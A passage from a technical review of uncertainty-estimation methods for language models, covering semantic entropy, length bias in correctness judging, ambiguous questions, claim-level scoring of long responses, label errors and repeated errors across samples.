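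The ceiling also affects short answers when a model has many possible guesses. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays has an entropy of 5.90 nats, but an estimate from ten samples can't exceed 2.30. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) notes that, in general, entropy computed from group counts tends to be too low, and that the error shrinks as the number of samples grows.

One remedy is to measure how similar the groups are, as *Beyond Semantic Entropy* proposes. Ten biographies that differ in one year would then get a lower uncertainty than ten that share nothing. But this relies on a tool that detects factual differences, and the general-purpose tool that Hoche and colleagues tested tended to obscure them. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups responses by the distance between their numerical representations. It warns that the entropy may be too low if distinct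 meanings end up in one loose group, which is the opposite of the error in the BSkyB case.

### Length

Length can also distort the tests themselves. To compute an AUROC, researchers need to know which responses are right, and they usually use software to compare each response with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the response "The capital of France is Paris" has a ROUGE-L of 0.29, so software with a pass mark of 0.3 would mark it wrong. Longer responses also tend to have lower sequence probabilities, so sequence probability would appear to have detected an error even though the response was right.

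Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They combined eight uncertainty scores with seven ways of judging correctness, on four question sets and four models. They also had four people label each of 450 responses.

Sequence probability mostly reflected response length. Its absolute rank correlation with the number of tokens was about 0.9, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same or exactly reversed order. The correlation was 0.3 for perplexity, and 0.3 and 0.1 for two versions of semantic entropy. Ranking responses by length alone did about as well as some of the uncertainty scores when software judged correctness by overlap in wording, but it came last when a language model judged correctness.

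The language model's judgments also matched the human labels more closely than ROUGE-L did. Its agreement with the labels was between 0.80 and 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement among the people was between 0.83 and 0.86. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, which several earlier studies had used, agreed with the human labels no better than chance.

Santilli and colleagues also prove that random mistakes in judging correctness make an AUROC noisier without favouring any method. Mistakes that correlate with an uncertainty score favour or penalise it systematically, so a larger test set doesn't remove the distortion. The researchers recommend using language models as judges after checking their judgements against people's, but warn that a judge and an uncertainty score could share some other bias, such as a preference for a certain writing style.

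Their study covers questions with one short answer. In longer text, some of the relationship between length and error is real, because a response with 20 claims has more chances to be wrong than a response with one. A correction that removed the whole effect of length would also remove this real relationship.

The usual correction for length is to average over tokens, as perplexity does. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that uncertainty doesn't depend on length, which is only sometimes roughly true. In their tests, averaging made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are short.

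Averaging can also hide a doubtful fact. Suppose a model gives a year a probability of 20% and every other token 95%. In a five-token answer, the geometric average is about 70%, which looks suspicious. In a 50-token answer, it is 92%, barely below the 95% it would be if the model were equally sure of every token.

### Several right answers

Many questions have more than one right answer, and a model that knows several may give different ones. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions. The question of what someone with type 1 diabetes lacks has only one right answer, insulin, while the question of which drug someone with type 2 diabetes could take has several, including metformin.

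If a question has one right answer, high entropy is always a bad sign, because no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. Low entropy is a less certain guide, since the model may be sure of a wrong answer. But Tomov and colleagues prove that this must be uncommon if the model is often confident and performs well on average.

Neither result holds if several answers are right. A model that splits its probability evenly between two drugs may have learned the options perfectly or may be guessing. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's probabilities can distinguish these cases.

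To test this, they needed a probability for each right answer to a question, which they estimated by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 mentions supporting Elsa and 91 supporting Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. They did this for 468 questions from one existing set and 2,553 from another, and named the new sets MAQA* and AmbigQA*. They measured a model's error by how far its probabilities were from these estimates, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p* ln(p*/p), where p* is the estimated true probability and p is the model's.

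The table gives the range of results for six models. Each figure is the chance that a score correctly ranks two questions by the size of the model's error, so guessing would give 0.5. The last row compares the answers of three different models.

| Score | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several (MAQA*) | Several (AmbigQA*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
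| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

All four scores did much worse on questions with several right answers, even iterative prompting, which was designed for such questions. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores tended to rate wrong answers as more certain than right ones.

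However, "error" in this study means divergence from the Wikipedia figures, so a model can have a high error without saying anything false. A model that answers Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time is always right, but its divergence is about 0.89 because it names Anna too rarely. A model that matches those figures has a divergence of zero and a higher entropy. The results show that these scores are poor at measuring how well a model has learned the range of answers, which is a different task from finding false answers.

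Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested how well the scores predict mistakes, counting any valid answer as correct. They trained a separate network to estimate whether a question is ambiguous, then used its estimate to combine two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for the rest. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA, a set with many ambiguous questions, and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. About 16% of TriviaQA's questions are ambiguous, according to labels from another language model, though researchers usually treat the set as unambiguous.

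Ambiguity may not explain all of the improvement. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues replaced the estimates with the actual ambiguity labels, the ratios rose only to 0.471 and 0.673. They suggest that the estimates helped more because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The estimates may also have helped because the ambiguity network receives other uncertainty scores as input and passes on some of their information. Consistent with this, the gain was much smaller when the error predictors already had all the scores, from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA.

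In the same experiments, a score based on the highest sequence probability among the samples beat semantic entropy on both datasets, with 0.483 on AmbigQA and 0.738 on TriviaQA before any adjustment for ambiguity. Grouping by meaning therefore doesn't always improve on the simplest score, even for short answers.

### Answers that never appear in the sample

A handful of samples may miss many of the answers a model could give. Semantic entropy doesn't account for this, because it rescales the probabilities of the sampled answers so that they add up to one.

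In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote his march *Crown Imperial* for. The five sampled answers are "george vi", with a probability of 0.4, and "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii", with 0.1 each. These probabilities add up to 0.8, so the model would give some other response 20% of the time. If all five were half as large, it would do so 60% of the time. Semantic entropy is about 1.55 bits in both cases, because rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 makes the two cases identical.

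Their alternative, evidential semantic entropy, keeps the missing probability and spreads it evenly over all the possible meanings, including one for "any other answer". It also allows for vague answers. "Queen elizabeth" could mean Elizabeth II or another Elizabeth, so the method divides its probability between the two. The resulting entropy is 1.83 bits in the first case and 2.20 in the second.

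They compared the method with seven others on ten models and four question sets. Each AUROC was based on 500 questions, with five samples per question. The method beat each of the others in a clear majority of the 40 combinations of model and question set, but often only slightly. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.832, against 0.817 for semantic entropy, and each figure has a margin of error of more than 0.02. For the same model, the probability of unseen answers alone did slightly better than the full method on two of the four question sets.

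The missing probability can indicate some doubt even when the samples agree. Falcon 40B wrongly named Charles Dickens as the creator of Wilkie Collins's character Sergeant Cuff. Semantic entropy was zero, but the samples accounted for only about 80% of the probability, so the new score was 0.47. The new score was also above zero, at 0.28, for a question that the model answered correctly. If a false answer had a probability close to 1, almost no probability would be missing and both scores would be near zero.

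The method doesn't work for long text, as Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge. A long text has a tiny overall probability even when every token is likely, and for the 100-token response described earlier it is about 1 in 38,000. Five such samples would leave more than 99.9% of the probability unseen, whether or not the model was uncertain about the facts. Averaging over tokens doesn't help, because the averaged values no longer add up to one over all possible responses. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so it can't be used with services that return only text.

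### Adapting the scores to long responses

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 scores under more realistic conditions in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They used Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini.

To use a score, a user has to choose a cutoff and reject responses that score above it. Bakman and colleagues chose cutoffs to catch a given share of wrong answers on one set of questions, then checked what share they caught on TriviaQA. With semantic entropy on Llama 3, the average gap between the intended and actual share was 3.5 percentage points when the cutoffs came from other TriviaQA questions, and 7.3 when they came from mathematics problems. When the score came from asking the model whether its answer was true, the gap grew from 3.5 to 25.5 points. A method with a good AUROC can therefore still be hard to use on unfamiliar questions.

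They then tried three ways of applying the scores to long responses, using 50 questions from a set of biographies and 50 from LongFact-Objects, which covers subjects such as chemistry, gaming and geography. In each case, GPT-4o mini first split the response into claims.

The first way, treating each claim as the answer to the original question, worked worst. For example, a claim about the year of George Orwell's birth is only a small part of a typical answer to "Who is George Orwell?", so a low probability for that claim alone is weak evidence that the year is wrong.

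The second way was to have the model write a question that the claim answers, such as "When was George Orwell born?", and then score the claim as a response to it. This generally worked better than the first way. The third way, generally the best, was to have the model answer the new question as well. If its answer matched the claim, they scored that answer, and if not, they gave the claim a high uncertainty. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores usually helped further.

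The two better methods succeed by turning a long response into a series of short questions, as the long-text version of semantic entropy also does. The scores were still noticeably worse at finding errors in long responses than in answers to short trivia questions, and worse on LongFact-Objects than on the biographies.

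## Tests of scores for each claim

Turning a claim into a short question is one of several ways to score the parts of a long response separately. Bouchard and colleagues compared the main ones under the same conditions. They describe every method as having three stages. It splits the response into sentences or claims, gives each a score from 0 to 1, and combines the scores into one for the whole response. Because two methods can differ in only one stage, the researchers could test whether a better result came from finer splitting or from better scoring.

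### Splitting the response

Bouchard and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to split responses into claims, instructing it to write one fact per line and avoid pronouns. The responses averaged 22 to 32 claims, or about five per sentence.

Two of the researchers manually checked 410 of these claims from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, 13 were unclear without their context, and three claims were missing. Outright mistakes in splitting therefore seem rare.

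Deciding how finely to split an answer is harder. The instructions include a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, divided into eight claims. Three of them overlap: that Collins was a Command Module Pilot, that he was one for Apollo 11, and that he was one for Apollo 11 in 1969. Broad claims such as "Michael Collins was an astronaut" are likely to be true and to appear in every sample, so a method that looks for repetition will get them right. Finer splitting can add more of these broad claims, which improves the method's results without making it any better at finding a wrong year.

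### Five scores for one claim

Suppose a model's biography of Ines Halvorsen, the invented chemist, places her childhood in Bergen, when she grew up in Trondheim. The software samples five more biographies. Three place her childhood in Bergen, one places it in Trondheim, and one leaves it out.

The support score is the share of sampled responses that entail the claim, which is 3/5 or 0.6. Bouchard and colleagues use a more general form:

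score(c) = (1/m) Σ η(y, c)

Here c is the claim, the sum runs over the m sampled responses y, and η measures how well y supports c. They calculate η with an entailment model, which gives three probabilities that add up to one. For the Bergen claim, these might be:

| Sampled biography | Entailment | Neither | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen (three samples) | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Trondheim | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
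| Childhood left out | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Averaging the probability of entailment over the five samples gives 0.58. *LUQ* ignores the "neither" column and divides entailment by the sum of entailment and contradiction, which gives 0.70. Using one minus the probability of contradiction gives 0.80. Most of the difference comes from the biography that leaves out her childhood, which counts as 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 respectively. The LUQ ratio is also unstable when both probabilities are small. If they were 0.03 and 0.01 for this biography, the ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.5.

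The main version of LUQ works on sentences and produces one score per question. It averages the ratio over all the sentences in a response and all the other samples, then repeats this for every response. In tests on biographies from six models, the correlation between this uncertainty and the share of supported facts ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. A variant called LUQ-Atomic uses claims instead of sentences.

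Entailment models can struggle with long texts, so matched-unit scoring splits the samples too and uses the best match in each:

score(c) = (1/m) Σ max η(s, c)

The formula takes the maximum over the units s of each sample. If η measures entailment, the Bergen claim again gets about 0.6, because two of the biographies contain nothing that entails it. If η is one minus the probability of contradiction, the formula fails, because an unrelated unit can give the maximum. In the Trondheim biography, that unit could be "She retired in 1989", which doesn't contradict a childhood in Bergen, so every sample scores close to 1.

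Question-based scoring generalises the long-text version of semantic entropy from Farquhar and colleagues. A language model writes a question that the claim answers, and the model under test answers it several times. For the claim that Ines Halvorsen grew up in Bergen, the question could be "Where did Ines Halvorsen grow up?" If four of six answers are Bergen and two are Trondheim, their semantic entropy is about 0.64 nats. Bouchard and colleagues also tried simpler measures, which compare the first answer with each of the others. If the first answer is Bergen and three of the other five match it, the score is 0.6. Their formula doesn't compare the answers with the claim, so the Bergen claim would get full confidence even if all six answers were Trondheim. Bakman and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether the model's answer matched the claim.

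Graph-based scoring comes from Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*. They pool the claims from several samples, merge duplicates, and draw a line between each claim and every response that entails it. The number of lines from a claim is its support count, but other measures also use the rest of the graph. The best in their tests was closeness centrality, which is high for a claim that is only a few steps from everything else. In the version that Bouchard and colleagues use, it is

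closeness(c) = (m + 2(n − 1)) / Σ d(c, v)

where m is the number of responses, n is the number of claims, and d(c, v) is the number of steps from c to each other point v in the graph. The numerator is the smallest possible total distance, so the highest score is 1.

Suppose there are five responses and 12 claims, and at least one claim appears in every response. The Bergen claim is one step from the three responses that contain it and three steps from the other two, for a total of 9. It is two steps from any claim that shares a response with it and four steps from any that doesn't. If it shares a response with nine of the other 11 claims, the total distance is 35 and its closeness is 27/35, or 0.77. A claim that is also in three responses, but shares them with only five other claims, has a closeness of 27/43, or 0.63.

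Claim-conditioned probability, the method from Fadeeva and colleagues described earlier, needs no extra samples. Suppose the model gave "Bergen" a probability of 45% and "Trondheim" 25%, with the rest on words that would start other claims. The score ignores those other words, so it is 0.45/0.70, or 0.64. The software checks up to ten alternatives for each word and gives function words such as "the" a score of 1. In their test, the method added only 3% to 8% to the running time, depending on the size of the entailment model. But it needs access to the model's probabilities, and the software has to find each claim's words in the original text, which failed for about 5% of the claims from one model.

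If the model put nearly all its probability on Bergen, all these methods would give the false claim a score close to 1.

### Results for claims and sentences

Bouchard and colleagues used five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote one original response and ten samples for each of 900 prompts. Of these, 500 asked for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves or mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each claim by comparing it with the subject's Wikipedia article, and the researchers excluded subjective claims. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 65% to 79% of claims counted as true.

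The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best method of each type for each model. The researchers tested best-match scoring only on sentences, because matching claims would have taken about 6,250 comparisons per prompt. They tested graph-based scoring only on claims.

| Type of score | Claims, biographies | Claims, science and geography | Sentences, biographies | Sentences, science and geography |
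|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support in samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Best match in each sample | – | – | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |
| Graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | – | – |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.53–0.64 |

False claims were easier to find than false sentences. A sentence may contain five claims, and one unsupported claim can make the whole sentence wrong, so only 35% to 58% of sentences counted as correct. A score for the whole sentence has to reflect one bad detail among several good ones.

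The best graph-based method beat the best support score in eight of the ten combinations of model and prompt set, but always by less than 0.01. The lead may be partly luck, since the best graph method was picked from five measures and the best support score from only three kinds. On biographies, closeness centrality alone matched the entailment-based support score or beat it by about 0.01, but it was about 0.01 behind on science and geography.

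The support score also requires fewer generations. With ten samples and 25 claims, it takes 11 beyond the original response, ten for the samples and one to split the original into claims. Graph-based scoring takes about 31, because a language model also has to split the samples and merge their claims. Question-based scoring takes about 176. Using fewer samples would reduce the support score's total further. Going from one sample to three raised its AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01.

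Calibration was moderate at best. The expected calibration error of the entailment-based support score was 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on the other prompts. PageRank, a graph measure based on how often a random walk visits each point, had errors of at least 0.63, although it ranked claims fairly well. The visits are divided among all the points in the graph, so each claim gets a score near zero even if it is almost certainly true. Rescaling the scores could fix this, but it requires labelled claims.

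A user also needs labelled claims to choose a cutoff score for accepting new ones. Using responses from Llama 4, Bouchard and colleagues chose cutoffs on one set of prompts and applied them to the other. They measured the results with F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims accepted. For the entailment-based support score on biographies, F1 was 0.840 with a cutoff chosen on other biographies and 0.812 with one chosen on science and geography. They conclude that cutoffs work well on other kinds of prompts. But about 69% of the claims in these biographies were true, so accepting every claim would do as well as the cutoff from science and geography, with an F1 of about 0.81.

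Neither Bouchard and colleagues nor Fadeeva and colleagues compared support in samples with claim-conditioned probability. On English biographies with automatic labels, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, 0.71 for Jais 13B and 0.58 for GPT-3.5. For GPT-3.5, only five alternatives per word were available to the method. These figures are lower than those for the support score, but the models, the people in the biographies and the labels all differed, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

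### Why a simple count does so well

Jiang and colleagues found a larger advantage for closeness centrality. On biographies and on paragraphs about other subjects, it beat the support score by 0.016 to 0.057 in AUROC, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. One likely reason is that their support score left many claims tied. A language model answered yes or no to whether each response supported each claim, so five responses allowed only six possible scores. Adding the model's stated confidence to the count, which breaks ties, improved the AUROC in ten of twelve tests. Bouchard and colleagues averaged probabilities instead, so their support score had few ties for a graph measure to break.

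The graph also adds little new evidence, only which claims appear together. Its lines and the support score both come from judgements about whether a response entails a claim. Jiang and colleagues found that false claims tend to be further from other claims in the graph, but false claims also tend to have less support, which a simple count already captures.

More surprisingly, Bouchard and colleagues found that entailment scores beat non-contradiction scores for every model on both sets of prompts, by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUROC. The main difference is that when a sample doesn't mention the claim, entailment counts this against the claim and non-contradiction ignores it. So whether a model's samples mention a claim is some evidence of its truth, at least in these tests. As noted earlier, leaving out a fact doesn't make a text less accurate, but a model may repeat well-known facts more often and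 also get them right more often.

However, the support score is also low for true facts that are less prominent. If Halvorsen did write a textbook on polymers but only one in ten biographies mentions it, that claim gets a score of about 0.1.

Question-based scoring avoids this by asking about the fact directly, but it did badly on single claims. Bouchard and colleagues explain why with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so correct answers can disagree. Asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away. A full sentence listing her professions leads to a better question, which may be why question-based scoring did better on sentences than on claims. Farquhar and colleagues, who got better results with this approach, also used larger units that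 could contain several claims. The missing comparison with the original claim may also have contributed to the poor results on single claims.

Best-match scoring based on non-contradiction did no better than guessing on science and geography, as expected from its formula, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50.

### Dropping doubtful claims

Software can also use claim scores to edit a response. It removes the claims with the lowest scores, and a language model writes a new text from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

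The filter also removes many true claims. Of every 100 original claims, 72 were true. About 45 of the 50 that remain are true, so the filter removes about 27 true claims and 23 false ones. The filtered text is shorter and more accurate, but about five of its 50 claims are still false. Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may trust such a text too much, because the filter deletes doubtful claims instead of flagging them. Their software therefore keeps the original response and all the claim scores.

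Jiang and colleagues make up for some of the loss by choosing claims from several samples instead of one. Their filtered texts had up to 18% higher factual precision than ordinary GPT-3.5 responses with the same number of claims.

### Biographies, science and geography

Bouchard and colleagues scored each response by averaging its claim scores, then measured how these averages correlated with the share of claims labelled true. The ranking of methods depended heavily on the subject. BERTScore, in the last row, compares whole responses by the similarity of their words in context, without splitting them into claims.

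| Score for the response | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support, entailment | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Support, non-contradiction | 0.36 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Questions, non-contradiction | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |

The two scores based on non-contradiction did about equally well on both sets. The other scores, which all fall when samples cover different facts, did much worse on science and geography.

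The choice of subjects may explain this. The biographies include obscure people, and *LUQ* reports that models are less accurate and less consistent about people who appear less often in Wikipedia. If a model invents different details in each sample, little overlap between samples is a sign of low accuracy. For the other set, Bouchard and colleagues chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category. Two accurate responses about a well-documented mountain can overlap little because there are so many facts to choose from.

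This is only a partial explanation. Averaged over each model's responses, the ten samples contained 2.6 to 3.2 times as many distinct claims as the original response for biographies, and 2.2 to 3.1 times as many for science and geography. The samples therefore varied by similar amounts, though possibly for different reasons. Bouchard and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that claim scores were less accurate on science and geography and averaging compounded the noise.

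For biographies, BERTScore came within about 0.05 of the best claim-based score for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but was 0.12 to 0.17 lower for the other three models. Splitting a response into claims can therefore help even if the aim is only to find the least reliable biographies. BERTScore also can't identify which claims to remove.

### Combining claim scores

If claim scores are calibrated, the average score in a response is an estimate of its factual precision. But different responses can have the same average. Suppose one response has 20 claims, each scored 0.86, and another has 19 claims scored 0.9 and one scored 0.1. Both average 0.86, but the second has an obvious claim to check.

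The minimum would be 0.86 for the first response and 0.1 for the second. It is useful for readers who want to know whether any claim is seriously doubtful, for example in a medical summary. When Bouchard and colleagues replaced the average with the minimum, the correlation with factual precision fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. That is a poor test of the minimum, because one bad claim has little effect on the precision of a long response. The minimum also tends to fall as responses get longer, because each added claim is another chance of an unusually low score.

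*AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average to keep minor topics from distorting the score of a long response. It estimates how strongly each unit of the response belongs to each theme, such as career or family, and calculates an average uncertainty for each theme. It then averages these uncertainties, weighting each theme by its size.

As printed, however, these formulas give the same result as a plain average. Suppose three claims have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The first belongs entirely to one theme, the third entirely to another, and the second equally to both. Each theme then has a size of 1.5, and the themes' uncertainties are about 0.27 and 0.73. These average to 0.5, as do the uncertainties of the three claims. The two averages always match because each claim's memberships add up to one and dividing by theme size cancels the weighting.

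Yet Luo and colleagues report that the themes helped. With GPT-4.1 mini on LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, the correlation between uncertainty and factual precision was −0.37 with themes and −0.20 without them. The printed formulas can't produce that difference, so either the software doesn't follow them or the two versions differed in some other way.

A second part of AGSC selects which sentences to count. If the other samples mostly neither entail nor contradict a sentence, the method compares the average probabilities of entailment and contradiction. If the two differ by more than 0.1, it splits the sentence into claims. Otherwise, it ignores the sentence as irrelevant. This step made the method about 60% faster than splitting every sentence, and removing it weakened the correlation on biographies from −0.71 to −0.51.

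It can also make AGSC miss invented facts. If a model invents an award in one response and no other sample mentions it, entailment and contradiction will both be unlikely, so AGSC may ignore the sentence. The entailment-based support score would give the same claim a score near zero. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method could skip false content if the entailment model makes a mistake, but here it could do so even though the entailment model is correct.

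### Errors in the labels

All of these results depend on labels from automatic fact-checkers. When Fadeeva and colleagues had people check 100 claims, the labels from their fact-checker were right only 77.2% of the time. The fact-checker's AUROC for finding false claims was 0.72, lower than the 0.78 of claim-conditioned probability, even though the fact-checker could look up Wikipedia. With 100 claims, that gap could be due to chance.

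Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel samples of 400 claims from each of four models. It agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences. This suggests that Gemini wasn't just favouring its own responses, though two models can make the same mistake. The researchers told the fact-checker to reject any claim that the Wikipedia article didn't support, so a true fact missing from the article counts as false. If a model repeats that fact in every sampled response, the support score looks worse than it is.

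Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, worked out how much random label errors matter. With equal numbers of true and false items, the expected fall in AUROC is

e × |2A − 1|

where e is the share of wrong labels and A is the true AUROC. If 10% of labels are wrong, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and a perfect one appears to have 0.90. Random errors therefore shrink the gaps between good methods, while the correlated errors that Santilli and colleagues studied can also change their order.

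### Tasks with exact answers

To avoid these errors, Amit and colleagues built SALT, a set of tasks whose full answers a program can calculate. The main results cover six tasks: multiplying matrices, computing the Kronecker product (a related operation), predicting the output of code, deducing which logical variables are true, converting DNA letters to their complements, and listing all the words of one kind in a passage. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and scored individual items, such as one number in a matrix, as well as whole lines. Most of their confidence scores came from token probabilities, and the rest came from asking the model.

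The scores ranked lines significantly better than individual items. When the researchers compared only items from the same response, the AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.7, in some cases no better than guessing. Calibration differed much less between items and lines. Asking models to reason first, or using models trained to reason, improved accuracy but worsened the ranking of items.

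How to read the biography results also depends on whether claims are ranked within one response or across many. Suppose a method gives a score of 0.9 to every claim in a biography with 19 true claims and one false one, and 0.4 to every claim in a biography with 8 true claims and 12 false ones. It can't tell true from false within either biography, so its AUROC within each is 0.5. But pooling all 40 claims gives an AUROC of 0.81, slightly above the best result from Bouchard and colleagues.

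They report one AUROC for each model and set of prompts, so some of the 0.72 to 0.80 on biographies may come from separating well-known people from obscure ones. The lower figures for science and geography, where every subject has a long Wikipedia article, would fit this. A reader with a single biography needs to know how well the scores rank the claims within it, and the overall AUROC doesn't measure that separately.

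SALT doesn't establish how well the support score does this, because Amit and colleagues didn't test methods that compare sampled responses, and calculating a matrix is a different task from recalling someone's life. Labels can also be misleading even when the correct answers are exact. SALT compares items by position, so if a model leaves one word out of a list, every later word moves up one place and usually counts as wrong, even though the model may have good reason to be confident in it. Amit and colleagues name this as one possible cause of the poor ranking of individual items. Allowing for such shifts raised measured accuracy, especially on the logic task, but they kept the stricter rule because a correct number in the wrong place in a matrix is still an error.

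## Repeated-sampling experiments on consistent errors

Several research groups have measured how often models repeat the same false answer across samples and tested which methods can still detect it. Nearly all their experiments use questions with one short answer that a program can check against a reference.

### Sixteen matching wrong answers

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines self-consistent errors strictly. The model answers a question once at temperature zero, which gives the "greedy" response, and then 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy response is wrong, the error is self-consistent when all 16 responses have the same meaning and inconsistent when any of them differ in meaning.

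The low sampling temperature raises the number of self-consistent errors in this study. Suppose a model has two possible one-word answers and gives the wrong one 80% of the time at a temperature of 1. The chance that all 15 samples are wrong is about 3.5%. At a temperature of 0.5, the model gives the wrong answer 94% of the time, and the chance rises to about 40%. Some of the questions that got the same wrong answer every time in this study would therefore get varying answers at a higher temperature.

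Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in five Qwen2.5 models and four Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they make up a larger share of the larger models' errors. These may not be the same errors the smaller models made, because a large model may settle on a wrong answer to a question where a small model's answers varied. The counts can't show how often this happens.

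To see which methods detect these errors, the researchers built two test sets for each model. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one set and all inconsistent errors in the other. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers, alongside the same number of right answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. The probe in the last row is a small network trained on labelled answers to predict errors from the model's internal activations.

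| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The AUROC of semantic entropy falls on self-consistent errors largely because of how those errors are defined. Tan and colleagues sorted errors by whether the samples agreed, which is also what semantic entropy measures. If every wrong answer in a test has an entropy of zero, no right answer can have less, so the AUROC can't be above 0.5, and it is below 0.5 if the samples for some right answers vary. In practice, it was between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two question sets.

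The other three results are more informative because those methods don't compare samples. Those methods also performed worse, so repeated errors resemble right answers in other ways. The probe held up best, but it needs labelled answers, and its AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73 when the researchers trained it on TriviaQA instead of SciQ.

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by whether the samples agree and whether the model gave the answer's tokens a high probability. Chauhan calls an error "entrenched" if it is both repeated and probable. Methods based on either property miss entrenched errors, and only an outside judge, such as a model from another company, can detect them. The experiments cover only short answers, but Chauhan suggests sorting each claim in a long response the same way, since a biography may contain an entrenched misconception alongside dates that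 change from sample to sample.

### How common repeated errors are

The share of errors that repeat depends on the model and on how a repeated error is defined. In *The Detectability Gap*, Pranav Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026) drew only three samples per question and counted an error if none contained the right answer. They called the error a "ghost" if at least two of the three answers agreed, and "flickering" otherwise. In one ghost error, a model answered all three times that Masahito Noto, who plays football, plays baseball. In a flickering error, a model asked who composed *The Mission* answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, but never the correct answer, Ennio Morricone.

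Across three question sets, ghosts made up 59% to 77% of errors for LLaDA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but only 16% to 30% for Dream 7B, the fourth model tested. These shares would be lower under Tan and colleagues' definition, which requires all 16 answers to match rather than two out of three.

Darshan and colleagues recognised that a score based on disagreement was bound to do badly on ghosts, so they also measured how similar the full responses were in wording and meaning. Ghosts were still harder to detect, by 0.08 to 0.29 in AUROC. Some gap is expected, though, because these measures compare the same three samples.

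A stricter test used only one sample at a time from LLaDA and Dream, diffusion models that start with masked text and fill it in over many steps. The researchers recorded when each model settled on the words of its answer and how confident it was at that point. For LLaDA, ghosts remained harder to detect on all three question sets, by about 0.1 in AUROC. For Dream, the difference was statistically significant on only one set. The AUROC for ghosts was between 0.60 and 0.79, so the way a model arrives at a single answer can reveal some errors that comparing answers can't.

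### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

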